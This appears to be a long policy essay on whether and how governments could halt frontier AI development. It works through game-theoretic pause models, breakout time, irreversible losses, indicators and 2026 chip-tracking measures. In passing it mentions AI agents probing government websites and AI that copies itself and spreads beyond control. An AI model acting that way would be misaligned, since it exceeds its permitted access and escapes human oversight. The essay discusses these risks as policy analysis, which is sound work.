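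The events of 2026 fit the objection better than the claim that the government is already captive to the industry. Taken alone, Trump's rejection of a slowdown after the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed government websites would suggest captivity. But his own administration forced a leading American company to withdraw two of its best models, senior Republicans negotiated a power to block others, and voters elected a senator who had campaigned for a pause. These institutions disagreed about AI, and some acted against the industry's immediate interests.

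The June order is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because officials acted to keep a capability from foreigners, not to slow its development. A government might still be willing to control who uses AI even as it loses any ability to halt AI development.

Next year's Congress will not settle the matter either. If Trump vetoes a halt, the cause will be his opposition, an obstacle that ends with his term at the latest. Captivity would be a better explanation if a president and a majority in Congress had promised a halt, still believed it necessary and had the legal power to order it, but held back because too many agencies and businesses relied on the next model.

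### When calling a halt impossible makes it harder

On 30 November, Amodei, whom legislators consult about what is possible, said that stopping or pausing AI is "infeasible". Casar replied the same night that "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", Common Dreams reported. If most legislators believe Amodei, they will not work on Casar's bill, officials will not prepare inspections, and a halt will become less feasible than when he spoke.

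The earlier example of a government in a stag hunt shows part of the effect. Let p be the probability, in its leaders' opinion, that the rival will go slowly. With the values from that example, the two choices are worth:

Going slowly: 67.5p + 20(1 − p)

Rushing: 50p + 35(1 − p)

Going slowly and rushing are worth the same when p, the chance that the rival holds back, is about 0.46. If leaders think that chance is 50 per cent, going slowly is worth 43.75 and rushing 42.5, so they go slowly. If a confident adviser persuades them that it is 40 per cent, rushing is worth 41 and going slowly 39, so they rush. The adviser's prediction has then helped to start a race, even though nothing about the rival had changed. When the rival sees them rush, it has more reason to rush too.

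This works only when a government's beliefs about the other side can change its decision. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would rush at any value of p, so no speech by Amodei would change its decision. Claims about enforcement mostly don't work this way either. An engineer's claim that inspectors could not find 10,000 hidden chips does not make the chips harder to find, although it may lead governments to stop paying for better ways to look.

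Exaggerating how feasible a halt is can also do harm. A government that wrongly believed its rival would stop could lose its lead or dismantle safeguards it needed. The best remedy for both mistakes is to state which kind of claim one is making. "Beijing would refuse" is a prediction that an offer could test, and people who repeat it without making an offer may prevent anyone from finding out whether it is true. Trump and Amodei have both cited China to justify continuing, but neither has made the case that China would refuse a mutual halt.

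### Surveillance and concentrated power

Some opponents of a halt think governments could choose one but should not, because enforcing it would require too much power. When Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said enforcing it would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, predicts that a federal AI department would control the approval of every frontier model and use that power to censor the models' output.

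Sacks's objection applies mainly to licensing. Officials who must approve a model's behaviour before release could demand political changes to it. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would not give them that opportunity, because enforcing it would require knowing how much compute a company used, not what its model said. Hendrycks's version would also exempt specialised models, such as those that predict protein shapes, and let companies keep selling access to existing models.

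How much surveillance a halt needs depends on its scope and length. For a year or two, governments could mostly watch large data centres, which few private citizens enter, but after that they would have to watch more and more ordinary people. Hodak's description is an exaggeration for a short halt on the largest training runs, but it could become accurate for a ban that lasted decades or began after a dangerous model had leaked.

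Several readers of the AI Futures Project's plan worried about who would hold these powers. One expected the National Security Agency, which already intercepts communications on a vast scale, to take charge. Another, who lives outside the United States, did not want any single government to control AI and preferred a body like the United Nations. International inspectors would reduce one country's advantage, though they might still pass secrets to their own governments.

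The government can intervene in AI without a new law. The June order came in a secret letter that cited a rule about military intelligence but did not specify the models' military uses. A statute could require officials to publish their thresholds, justify each order to a judge and seek renewal after a fixed period. These limits would answer part of the objection and might win over some of the legislators whose votes a halt would need.

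## Gradual decline or a point of no return

Enforcement, cost and political will all change with time, so governments that could halt frontier AI today might be unable to in 2030. Writers use "closing window", "deadline" and "point of no return" interchangeably for this loss, but the terms imply different things about waiting. A closing window suggests that a halt becomes a little harder with each month of delay. A deadline or point of no return suggests that the option ends on a certain date or with a single event, so a delay of a few months could make no difference or make a halt impossible.

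### Three ways to lose the option

Growing dependence on AI is the clearest case of gradual decline. Every year a few more hospitals lose the staff who could schedule operations without software, and a halt on inference becomes a little more disruptive. No particular year matters more than the others, so a government that acts in 2029 instead of 2028 causes more disruption but faces much the same choice.

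A gradual decline in the feasibility of a halt produces a threshold if the halt must satisfy a fixed requirement. In Furman's simulation, the output lost by ending the data-centre boom rises from 0.3 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 0.7 per cent at the end of 2028. In about late 2027, a government that would accept a loss of at most 0.5 per cent would lose the option of ending the boom, although nothing in the economy would change suddenly at that point.

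Algorithmic progress can create a threshold that does not depend on anyone's budget. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets anyone keep sixteen chips without monitoring. If training a dangerous model takes 50,000 chips, better methods that cut the number to 5,000 barely weaken the rule, because sixteen are still far too few. Once sixteen are enough, the rule no longer prevents people from training such a model.

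A halt can also lose its value overnight. Suppose a company finishes training a model on Thursday, and the model can automate AI research. On Wednesday, governments could have prevented the danger by closing one cluster. By Friday, no rival can confirm that the company has deleted every copy, so governments have to control every cluster able to run the model. Governments may get no warning of this change, because the company's chips are as easy to find on Friday as they were on Wednesday.

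### The agreement clock

Gan's model of a pause between two rival countries is the best worked example of a threshold. Its response window is the time one country has to discover the other's breakout and restart before losing its position. For the leading country, this window is the follower's catch-up time, which starts at 12 months, minus any delay in restarting.

Both countries keep buying chips during the pause, and in the example compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so a follower that cheated would do its own research twice as fast after one year of the pause and four times as fast after two, but it could not copy the leader any faster. Its catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

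Gan then asks whether the countries would still want the agreement. He gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a further 4, and assumes that the two would share control equally in a pause or an open race. He subtracts 0.8 for the cost of development or 0.2 for the cost of pausing. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. The three outcomes that matter for the decision to cheat are then worth:

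- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- A successful breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

A cheat who is caught in time ends up in an open race, worth 1.0. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret project, in findings a month, and w the response window in months. The chance that a breakout stays hidden for the whole window is e^(−mw). Cheating is no better than complying if

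3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

The number 0.383 measures how tempting a breakout is. Dividing it by the response window gives how much monitoring is needed, so halving the window doubles the monitoring required.

Monitoring also costs each country 27m, on the same scale as the values above. A country will join only if what remains is worth at least as much as racing:

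2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0

This limits m to 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months on average. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383 / 0.0556). The next table shows how the agreement gets closer to that limit.

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Cost of monitoring | Value left (racing is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
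| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. Until then, the value of the agreement declines smoothly. Afterwards, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections, even though inspectors could still deter cheating in month 24.

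The date is very sensitive to the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost twice as much, the window would have to be at least 13.8 months, but only 12 are available on the first day, so the countries would never agree. If it cost half as much, 3.4 months would be enough, and the agreement would last the full 36 months of the pause in Gan's example. The window would be long enough until month 31.8, and from then on a cheat would not have time to overtake before the other country restarted on schedule.

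Slow reactions also shorten the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart after an alarm, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the effect would be the same as that of a two-month delay.

The date also depends on the share of the follower's early progress that comes from copying, which is about four-fifths in the main example. If the share were about two-fifths, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months and the agreement would last only until month 2.5. If the follower copied nothing, it would catch up in six months, and there would be no agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring.

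Gan chose nearly all of these inputs for illustration. The national values, the risks in the game, the costs, the growth of compute and the 12-month window for answering a breakout by the leader are all assumptions. As Gan writes, "The clock comes from the physics; the date comes from chosen inputs." The physics is also simplified because it leaves out better methods that researchers might leak during the pause. Such leaks would shorten the window further.

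A country does not necessarily lose its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes the frozen frontier. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass a leader that waited all 36 months, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Overtaking the leader matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead decisively, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

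A pause can also become more feasible as it continues. The game assumes much milder risks than Gan's simulation, where a race from the start ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. Under the simulated risks, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement is then workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The two countries would have to trust each other for the first six months.

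Month 18.9 is not a point of no return either. If monitoring had become a sixth cheaper by month 24, both countries would again prefer the agreement. But if they had resumed racing in the meantime, a new pause would have to start from more capable models, and progress beyond those might be faster.

### Breakout time

Negotiators have designed an agreement around such a window before. In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme. The White House defined breakout time as how long Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one nuclear weapon if it broke its commitments. The deal was meant to extend this from two or three months to at least a year for the first decade, which would give other governments time to notice and respond.

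The limits on Iran's equipment and materials served that target. Iran had to cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98 per cent, and for ten years it could not add to the stockpile with its advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Breakout time was only the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a country with enough uranium would still have to overcome several technical hurdles, including designing the explosive device. Negotiators chose a stage that inspectors could measure and that came before a finished bomb.

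Iran's breakout time was also expected to shrink. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated in *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* that, even if Iran fully complied with the nuclear deal, its breakout time would fall to about ten weeks from year 13 and to less than three weeks from year 16, as the deal's limits expired. The negotiators had written those expiry dates into the deal, whereas in Gan's example the window shrinks because compute grows, without any change to the rules.

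Political decisions ended Iran's one-year window long before year 13. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. In January 2019, American intelligence agencies still put the breakout time at about a year. The Arms Control Association (2021) put it at three to four months by December 2020.

A proposal published shortly before Trump's September 2026 summit with Xi would define an AI pause in the same way. Besides asking whether a model was dangerous, governments would limit models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team that broke the rules would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous model. In the proposal, "dangerous" means that the AI could improve itself without human help or help people carry out attacks with biological weapons.

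The limit must be well below the dangerous level because AI speeds up its own development. In Gan's scenario, developers working at full speed need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second only three. If a pause froze AI at the halfway point, a leader that broke the pause could finish in about three months, even though the frozen models might be safe to use.

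Governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or fewer chips. Chip limits alone would have to be severe. If research speed doubles only when compute quadruples, as Gan assumes, halving a cheater's research speed requires cutting its chips by three quarters.

The proposal would also require destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's most capable models, and lowering the permitted level again if someone published a much more efficient method. These are its weakest parts. Nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted a model. Open models are also only six to eight months behind the frontier by the proposal's own estimate, so even honest deletion would gain little time.

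Breakout time is also harder to measure for AI. Inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, and physicists knew how much uranium a bomb needed. Nobody knows how much compute or which discoveries separate today's models from a dangerous one. The proposed target is therefore three years, in the hope that the true figure is at least one. That margin is sensible, but nobody knows whether it is large enough. Breakout time is still a useful concept because it makes governments compare the time a cheat would need with the time they would need to stop it.

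### Which losses are permanent

A point of no return requires a loss that governments cannot undo, whether the loss is gradual or sudden. Expelling inspectors causes a sudden loss, but a government can readmit them. Better training methods spread gradually, and no government can make researchers forget them.

Barnett rates how hard it would be to reverse each of 15 developments that could leave governments without the option of restraint. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. He also marks which of them could lead directly to the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

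| Barnett's rating | Could lead directly to a dangerous model | Other developments |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that improve by running for longer | Creation of a dangerous model; its release; release of AI that can run and copy itself without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training across many small sites; geopolitical change | Failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI |
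| Reversible | Subverted chip monitors; refusal of inspections | Unwillingness to enforce the rules; influence of AI companies |

The five that are almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Barnett cites a RAND report on how governments might respond to a dangerous AI that was spreading by itself. Its options include setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, and trying to shut down the global internet. Barnett doubts even these would be enough, partly because some data centres have shielding against such pulses.

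The changes that are difficult to reverse mostly involve physical stocks or the habits of many people. Governments could in principle collect a million scattered chips, but it would take years and a great deal of cooperation.

A reversible development can still have a permanent result. Subverting monitors or refusing inspections can lead directly to someone creating a dangerous model. Unwillingness to enforce the rules can do so indirectly. If nobody punishes violations of a ban on research, researchers may find methods that let a developer train a dangerous model below the legal limit. A new president could start enforcing the ban, but the methods would still be known.

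The ratings are Barnett's own judgement of how hard each loss would be to undo. They do not measure how likely each loss is, so they cannot be used to tell which one governments will probably suffer first. They also apply to his particular plan, which relies mainly on limiting the compute used in training. For example, better methods permanently weaken any fixed compute threshold, but governments can respond by lowering it, until a dangerous model needs so little compute that they would have to monitor ordinary computers.

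### Deadlines when nobody can see the threshold

Barnett thinks that nobody can locate thresholds in AI capabilities in advance, just as nobody can for the spread of chips. Nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a model could speed up AI research enough to produce a dangerous successor. He concludes that governments may discover a point of no return only after passing it.

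Climate researchers have a similar problem and set deadlines anyway. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) estimated the last year in which governments could start cutting emissions and still have a chosen probability of keeping global warming below a chosen limit in 2100. They used a probability because nobody knows exactly how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet. They built a simple climate model that reproduces the average and spread of results from a set of much larger models, ran it many times with random variation, and counted how often warming stayed below the limit.

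Their date depends on the warming limit, the probability of success that governments require, and how fast they can act. The next table gives the dates for a limit of 2°C, assuming no large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air. In the first two cases, the share of renewable energy rises by a fixed number of percentage points each year. In the last, emissions from fossil fuels end immediately, which the researchers include only as an extreme.

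| Required chance of staying below 2°C | Renewables rise 2 points a year | Renewables rise 5 points a year | Emissions end at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2040 | 2050 | 2056 |
| 67% | 2035 | 2045 | 2051 |
| 90% | 2026 | 2036 | 2042 |
| 95% | 2022 | 2032 | 2038 |

On these figures, a government in late 2026 that could add only two points a year would be nine years ahead of its deadline if it required a 67 per cent chance, but four years late if it required 95 per cent, even though the climate would be the same.

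Utrecht University's *Deadline for climate action*, the press release for the study, said that humanity could cross a point of no return if governments did not act decisively by 2035. That date applies only to the slowest of the three policies and a 67 per cent chance of success. The chance declines smoothly with delay, and a government that started in 2040 at the same two points a year would still have a 47 per cent chance. The "point of no return" depends on the chance of success that the researchers chose as the cutoff, much as Furman's rising cost became a threshold only when a government set a budget.

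The dates are still useful. Matthias Aengenheyster said in the press release that a point of no return contains information about time, which helps in debating how urgent action is. A government that disputes the 67 per cent or the two points a year can change either figure and calculate a new date.

The same method works for AI, although the inputs are much poorer. Suppose that a dangerous model would need ten times as much compute as Astra with today's methods. If methods become 3, 10 or 60 times more efficient each year, then after 9.3, 4.4 or 2.5 years the sixteen chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could train the model in a year or less. Suppose also that the three rates are equally likely, and that governments must restrict research and tighten the chip limits before that happens. The time they need to prepare plays the same part as the speed of the switch to renewable energy.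 The table gives the latest they could start preparing, in years from late 2026.

| Accepted chance of being too late | Governments need six months to prepare | Governments need two years to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| One-third | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Governments that need two years to prepare and will accept a one-in-three chance of failure could wait until early 2029. If they will accept no chance of failure in any of the three cases, they have until about mid-2027. Preparation time matters as much as the technology, because cutting it from two years to six months gives governments another year and a half in every row.

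Even when an event would be sudden and has no visible threshold, a government can set a deadline for acting by deciding how much risk it will accept. If there is a 2 per cent chance each month that some developer creates a dangerous model, the chance that this has happened reaches nearly 10 per cent after five months and 33 per cent after 20. A government that accepts a one-in-ten risk has about five months, even though the event could come next week or never. Because the government does not know the date, its chance of acting in time falls steadily even if the loss is sudden.

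The same approach changes Gan's result, because a cheat succeeds 68 per cent of the time under his agreement and leaders could insist on better odds. If they would accept at most a 60 per cent chance of successful cheating, the agreement would last until about month 10 instead of month 18.9. If they would accept at most 50 per cent, the response window would have to be about 12.5 months, so the agreement could not start. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with the 50 per cent limit would last until about month 22.

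Climate researchers have better evidence for their probabilities. When Aengenheyster and colleagues varied the settings of their model, the deadlines usually moved by no more than a few years. The equal odds on the three rates of algorithmic progress and the 2 per cent monthly chance of a dangerous model are guesses, and different guesses could move an AI deadline by several years in either direction. The calculation is worth doing mainly because it makes the guesses explicit. Even the climate researchers expect people to recognise only in hindsight that a temperature threshold has been crossed.

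### Different halts have different thresholds

No single date can mark the point of no return for every kind of halt. A company can pause its own training at any time, so that option has no such point, though the pause may achieve less as rivals get closer. A country can safely halt alone only for as long as its rival needs to catch up. That time is 12 months in Gan's main example and would shrink gradually as the rival improved.

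A joint pause between equal rivals can also fail because neither has a lead to protect it if the other cheats. In Gan's model, such a pause could start only if a side that cheated would need a lead of at least 6.9 months to do something decisive. If it would need a year's lead, the pause could last until month 12.4.

| Halt | What would defeat it | How the loss would arrive | Could governments recover it? |
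|---|---|---|---|
| By one country | The rival closes the gap | Gradually | Only by rebuilding a lead |
| Joint pause with growing compute | The response window becomes too short | At a threshold | Yes, with cheaper monitoring or faster responses |
| Fixed cap on training runs | Small clusters can train a dangerous model | At a threshold | Only by lowering the cap or the chip limit |
| Training halt meant to keep dangerous models from existing | Someone trains one | Suddenly | Almost certainly not |
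| Halt on inference | Essential services cannot run without AI | Gradually, until a service has no alternative | With difficulty, by rebuilding the old methods |

Some of these dates depend on the terms of the agreement. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If both countries also stopped adding chips, the window would stay at 12 months, and the threshold in month 18.9 would disappear. The cap on training runs would still weaken, because researchers could keep finding better ways to use the chips they already had.

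The losses can also compound. If someone released a dangerous model in 2030, hospitals and power companies might already depend on AI that runs on the same kind of hardware. Inspectors would then have to find the dangerous model without shutting down the AI that hospitals and power companies use.

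## Choosing indicators and acting before the answer is known

Governments cannot see most of the thresholds at which they would lose the option of a halt, but every year they have to decide whether to spend anything on keeping it. No indicator will give the date they will lose it, but a good one can show whether the chance of losing it in the coming year is rising. Governments need an estimate of that chance to work out how much to spend.

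### Four tests for an indicator

Rising test scores, which news articles often chart to show the speed of AI, are a poor guide to feasibility because they don't concern any particular halt. They may mean that someone is close to training a dangerous model, but they don't show whether inspectors could find the chips. The number of chips that governments have lost track of is more useful because it directly affects whether a cap on training runs could be enforced, though it hardly affects whether one company could decide to stop.

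An indicator should also track a cause of the loss, not a symptom. Investment in AI as a share of output, a popular measure of how hard a halt would be to bear, is mostly a symptom. Unpaid debt or services that no longer work without AI could make a halt ruinous, and both can grow while investment falls. For example, companies might stop building data centres because they have enough, while hospitals keep becoming more dependent on AI.

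Governments must be able to see that a halt is becoming infeasible while they can still carry one out. Thousands of downloads of a dangerous model would be strong evidence that a training halt was no longer enough, but that evidence would come too late to help.

Finally, the indicator should show whether governments could undo the loss. They have less reason to wait when the loss would be permanent, as with better training methods, than when a later leader could reverse it, as with a refusal of inspections.

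| Indicator | Halt it bears on | Cause or symptom | Observable in time? | Could governments undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untracked chips | Cap on training runs | Cause | Roughly, from sales records and smuggling cases | With difficulty |
| Compute needed for a fixed capability | Cap on training runs | Cause | Yes, but estimates differ widely | Almost certainly not |
| A rival's lag, in months | Halt by one country | Symptom of the rival's research speed and copying | Yes, for models it has released | Only by rebuilding a lead |
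| Share of AI research done by AI | Halt meant to prevent dangerous models | Cause | Only if companies report it | Almost certainly not |
| Investment as a share of output | Halt that stops data-centre building | Mostly a symptom | Yes, every quarter | Yes, at the price of a slump |

The two symptoms are the easiest to observe, which may be why they come up so often in public debate. Governments could measure the causes better. For example, a public laboratory could train a model of the same ability every year with the best published methods and record how many operations it took. The count would be higher than the true figure because it would miss any methods that companies keep secret.

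The share of research done by AI is harder to interpret. Barnett points out that benchmarks often fail to capture important abilities, so test results are hard to translate into a level of risk. A government could learn that AI did half of a company's research and still not know whether the danger begins at 40 per cent or 90.

### Two ways to be wrong

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill to make chipmakers track the AI chips they export. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from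 an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But on 30 November the company announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its tracking software.

If Congress had believed the association in March, it would have given up a useful tool for a reason that was at best premature. Similarly, a government that wrongly decides a halt is impossible may stop paying for inspection tools, and the engineers who would have built them may find other work. Carlsmith warns that such pessimism between rivals can also be self-fulfilling.

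People may also dismiss a short halt because a long one would fail. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods have halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He therefore doubts that governments could sustain a halt for decades. He still thinks a large coalition could maintain one for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research.

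The opposite mistake is to assume that a halt will still be possible later. A government might plan to start counting chips in 2030, only to find that smugglers had already scattered too many of them. It might also keep enforcing a cap on training runs after small clusters had become good enough to evade it, so that the halt stopped only law-abiding companies.

A government that decides too early that a halt is infeasible can recover if it changes its mind while the chips can still be counted, but a government that learns too late that someone has leaked a dangerous model cannot. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for clearer signals. That is good advice when the possible loss is permanent and the preparations are cheap and harmless. Otherwise, whether to act early depends on the likelihood and size of the harms from acting and from waiting.

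### How much the option is worth

A government can compare the cost of keeping the option with the loss it risks by letting it go. Let c be the yearly cost, h the chance of losing the option this year if nobody acts, q the chance that the government will want a halt, and B the loss if it wants one and cannot have it. Keeping the option is worth the money when

c < h × q × B

Suppose that h is 10 per cent, q is 20 per cent and B is 100, in any unit. The expected loss from doing nothing for a year is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2, so the government should pay up to 2, even though it sees an 80 per cent chance that it will never want a halt.

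The formula makes several simplifying assumptions, and changing them changes the answer.

| Change to the example | Most the government should pay per year |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The measures only halve the chance of losing the option | 1 |
| The government could recover the option later at a cost of 10 | 0.2 |
| Events that destroy the option also double the chance of wanting a halt | 4 |
| The measures bring a 1 per cent yearly chance of an abuse of power that costs 100 | 1 |
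| The same, with a 3 per cent chance of abuse | Nothing, even if the measures are free |

The third row shows why it matters whether governments could undo a loss. If they could, they could safely let the option lapse and restore it only when they needed it. The fourth row is probably realistic for some losses, since the leak of a dangerous model would make a halt harder to carry out and more urgent.

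In the last two rows, the government bears the risk of abuse whether or not it ever wants a halt, so q does not reduce it. That is why a 3 per cent chance of abuse outweighs a 10 per cent chance of losing the option.

Indicators help the government revise h. If a new count of smuggled chips led it to raise h from 10 to 20 per cent, it could justify paying twice as much.

B is the hardest number to estimate. It is smaller than the loss from an AI catastrophe, because a halt might not prevent one and would delay the benefits of safe AI. To weigh that delay, Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75 per cent a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. He calculates that, even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of restraint would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by between 0.1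 and 1 percentage point. He thinks reductions of that size would be easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. B is therefore large only if governments would use a halt to make AI safer, and could be close to zero if they would simply wait.

The costs are easier to find. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. If tighter controls ended those sales, they would cost Nvidia about $9.6 billion a year in revenue. With the probabilities in the example, the controls would be worth that cost if B were at least $480 billion, or about 1.4 per cent of a year's US output. Anyone who thinks an uncontrollable AI could do serious damage would put B far higher. The calculation favours the controls, though, because it assumes they would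 remove the whole risk of losing the option.

### Barnett's five measures in December 2026

As steps short of a halt, Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop ways of monitoring chips, require companies to report what their models can do, and engage in diplomacy. He calls the costs of these steps "relatively small" but gives no figures. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, had earlier called the capacity to halt an "Off Switch". They argued that building it should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need for a halt, and that it would also help governments deal with terrorism and other threats.

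By early December 2026, the United States had gone furthest with tracking. Barnett would require every new chip to prove its location in order to work, using a mechanism its owner cannot turn off. Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, is much weaker. It is a small program on the customer's servers that reports the identity and location of their chips. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that it is neither a locator built into the chip nor a remote off switch. An operator who meant to sell chips to a forbidden buyer could presumably remove it.

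Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free. Nvidia is making it compulsory only for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. The tool covers a little over 100,000 chips, about 1% of the world total of ten million assumed in the earlier example.

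The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring a tracking or inventory system for all advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December the last committee leader whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Act is very likely to become law, but it may be slow to take effect. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger with no legal training, the March version gave officials up to a year to impose the first requirement. Officials could also choose "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to put the chips back. In the illustrative example, a year's delay has an expected cost of 2.

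The Commerce Department has also begun to control who may rent chips. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The department expects suppliers to keep records of the checks data centres make on who owns their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies.

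These records would help inspectors during a halt, but the limit would not. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need about fifteen days to perform 10^24 operations, the most the draft treaty allows for any training run. A company could therefore stay below the American limit and still exceed the treaty's limit twice a month. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says the rule is meant to stop customers from using foreign data centres to get round limits on chip shipments (BIS 2026).

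The rule may not last. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing power was a service outside its rules. BIS had also supported a separate bill to give it authority over such sales, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority.

To keep the supply chain concentrated, Barnett would limit exports of chipmaking machines, at a minimum by allowing them only to countries likely to accept inspections later. The Match Act, which is also in the defence bill, would have American officials negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan and then impose controls on foreign companies' sales. An earlier version would have banned ASML and its competitors from maintaining restricted machines in China, but lawmakers softened it late in the process to require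 permission instead. Much of the cost would fall on allies, since ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year.

Chip monitoring, which in Barnett's plan means distinguishing training from inference, has progressed less. The American measures concern where chips are and who uses them, not what they are computing. Barnett wants governments to fund the research or make monitoring a condition for chipmakers, and he warns that prototypes will have to be made able to withstand attacks by states.

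Reporting depends heavily on companies' cooperation. Barnett wants companies to report their models' abilities, safety incidents and stocks of chips, and wants employees who speak out to be protected. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report serious safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. At the federal level, testing before release is still voluntary.

Diplomacy has produced an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as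 an incident, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Barnett proposes a diplomatic step much more modest than a treaty, in which the two governments would tell each other where their main data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. That would give each practice at checking the other's statements, and some warning if the other came close to building a dangerous model.

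### When the preparations do harm

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power over AI. Within a country, a regulator can approve a product without controlling it. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but does not build them. No neutral body has that role among states, so he fears that a single dominant country or a joint international project might end up controlling both the rules and the most powerful AI.

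Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, concede part of this. They rate four possible futures for the risk that the world gets stuck under a harmful order, such as a permanent global dictatorship. A halt gets a medium rating for this risk, though they rate its other risks as low. Continued development with light regulation also gets a medium rating, and a race led by the US government gets a high one. These ratings are their judgements, but they suggest that worry about concentrated power is not enough reason to prefer the status quo.

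The risk varies greatly between measures, so governments should apply the rule to each one separately. A register of large data centres gives officials little power over anyone, but an authority that could refuse to renew chip licences that expired twice a day would have power over every hospital and newspaper that relied on those chips. Carlsmith thinks a system able to rule out secret research on algorithms would be much more frightening than one that only monitored chips. In the example, that is the difference between a 1 per cent and a 3 per cent chance of abuse, and it decides whether the measure is worth having. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date.

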